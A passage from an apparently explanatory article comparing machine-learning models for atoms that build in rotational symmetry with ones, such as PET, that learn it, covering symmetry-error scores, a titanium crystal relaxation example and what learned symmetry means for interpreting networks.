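| Shifts within a repeating cube 10 ångströms wide | About 1 million |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

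These rough estimates explain why PET learns rotational symmetry while its architecture guarantees symmetry under shifts and reordering. Equivariant models can also omit some symmetries. Hänseroth and Dreßler point out that many build in rotations but not reflections.

They scored each model on how closely its energies and forces followed exact rotation symmetry. The model families with built-in symmetry scored close to 1, and those that learn it scored close to 0. A score near 0 means the departure from symmetry was several times larger than a tolerance they chose, so it does not necessarily mean the model's predictions are inaccurate.

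A symmetry error that is negligible on average can still determine the outcome for a highly symmetric input. In a perfect body-centred cubic crystal of titanium, symmetry requires the force on every atom to be zero. An equivariant model therefore leaves the crystal in this arrangement, although other arrangements have lower energy. When Bigi and colleagues let PET adjust the crystal, tiny errors in its predictions pushed the atoms towards a different structure. They note that this may be useful, because the original arrangement was unstable.

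PET also adjusted 256,963 other crystals. Software detected the original symmetry in 70% of the results under its usual tolerance and in 88% under a looser one.

### Reading a learned symmetry

A researcher who wants to use a learned symmetry to interpret a network first has to find it, a step that a hard constraint makes unnecessary. Finding it means choosing inputs and transformations, working out how the activations change, and measuring the exceptions. The result depends on which inputs the researcher chooses.

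The difference remains even when the outputs are equally good. Averaging over rotations can make PET's predictions almost exactly symmetric, but each run still passes through the same unconstrained layers. The theorem that guarantees symmetric layers does not cover networks like PET, whose symmetry is only approximate.

One advantage of a learned symmetry for interpretation is that it can reveal structure nobody thought to build in, such as the rotated copies in InceptionV1.

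No study seems to have directly compared how easily people can read a network with built-in symmetry and one that learned the same symmetry. The closest is the jet experiment by Konar and colleagues, but its measure favoured the constrained networks. Researchers also lack an agreed measure for such a comparison. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls evaluating interpretability an open problem outside artificial examples with known features.
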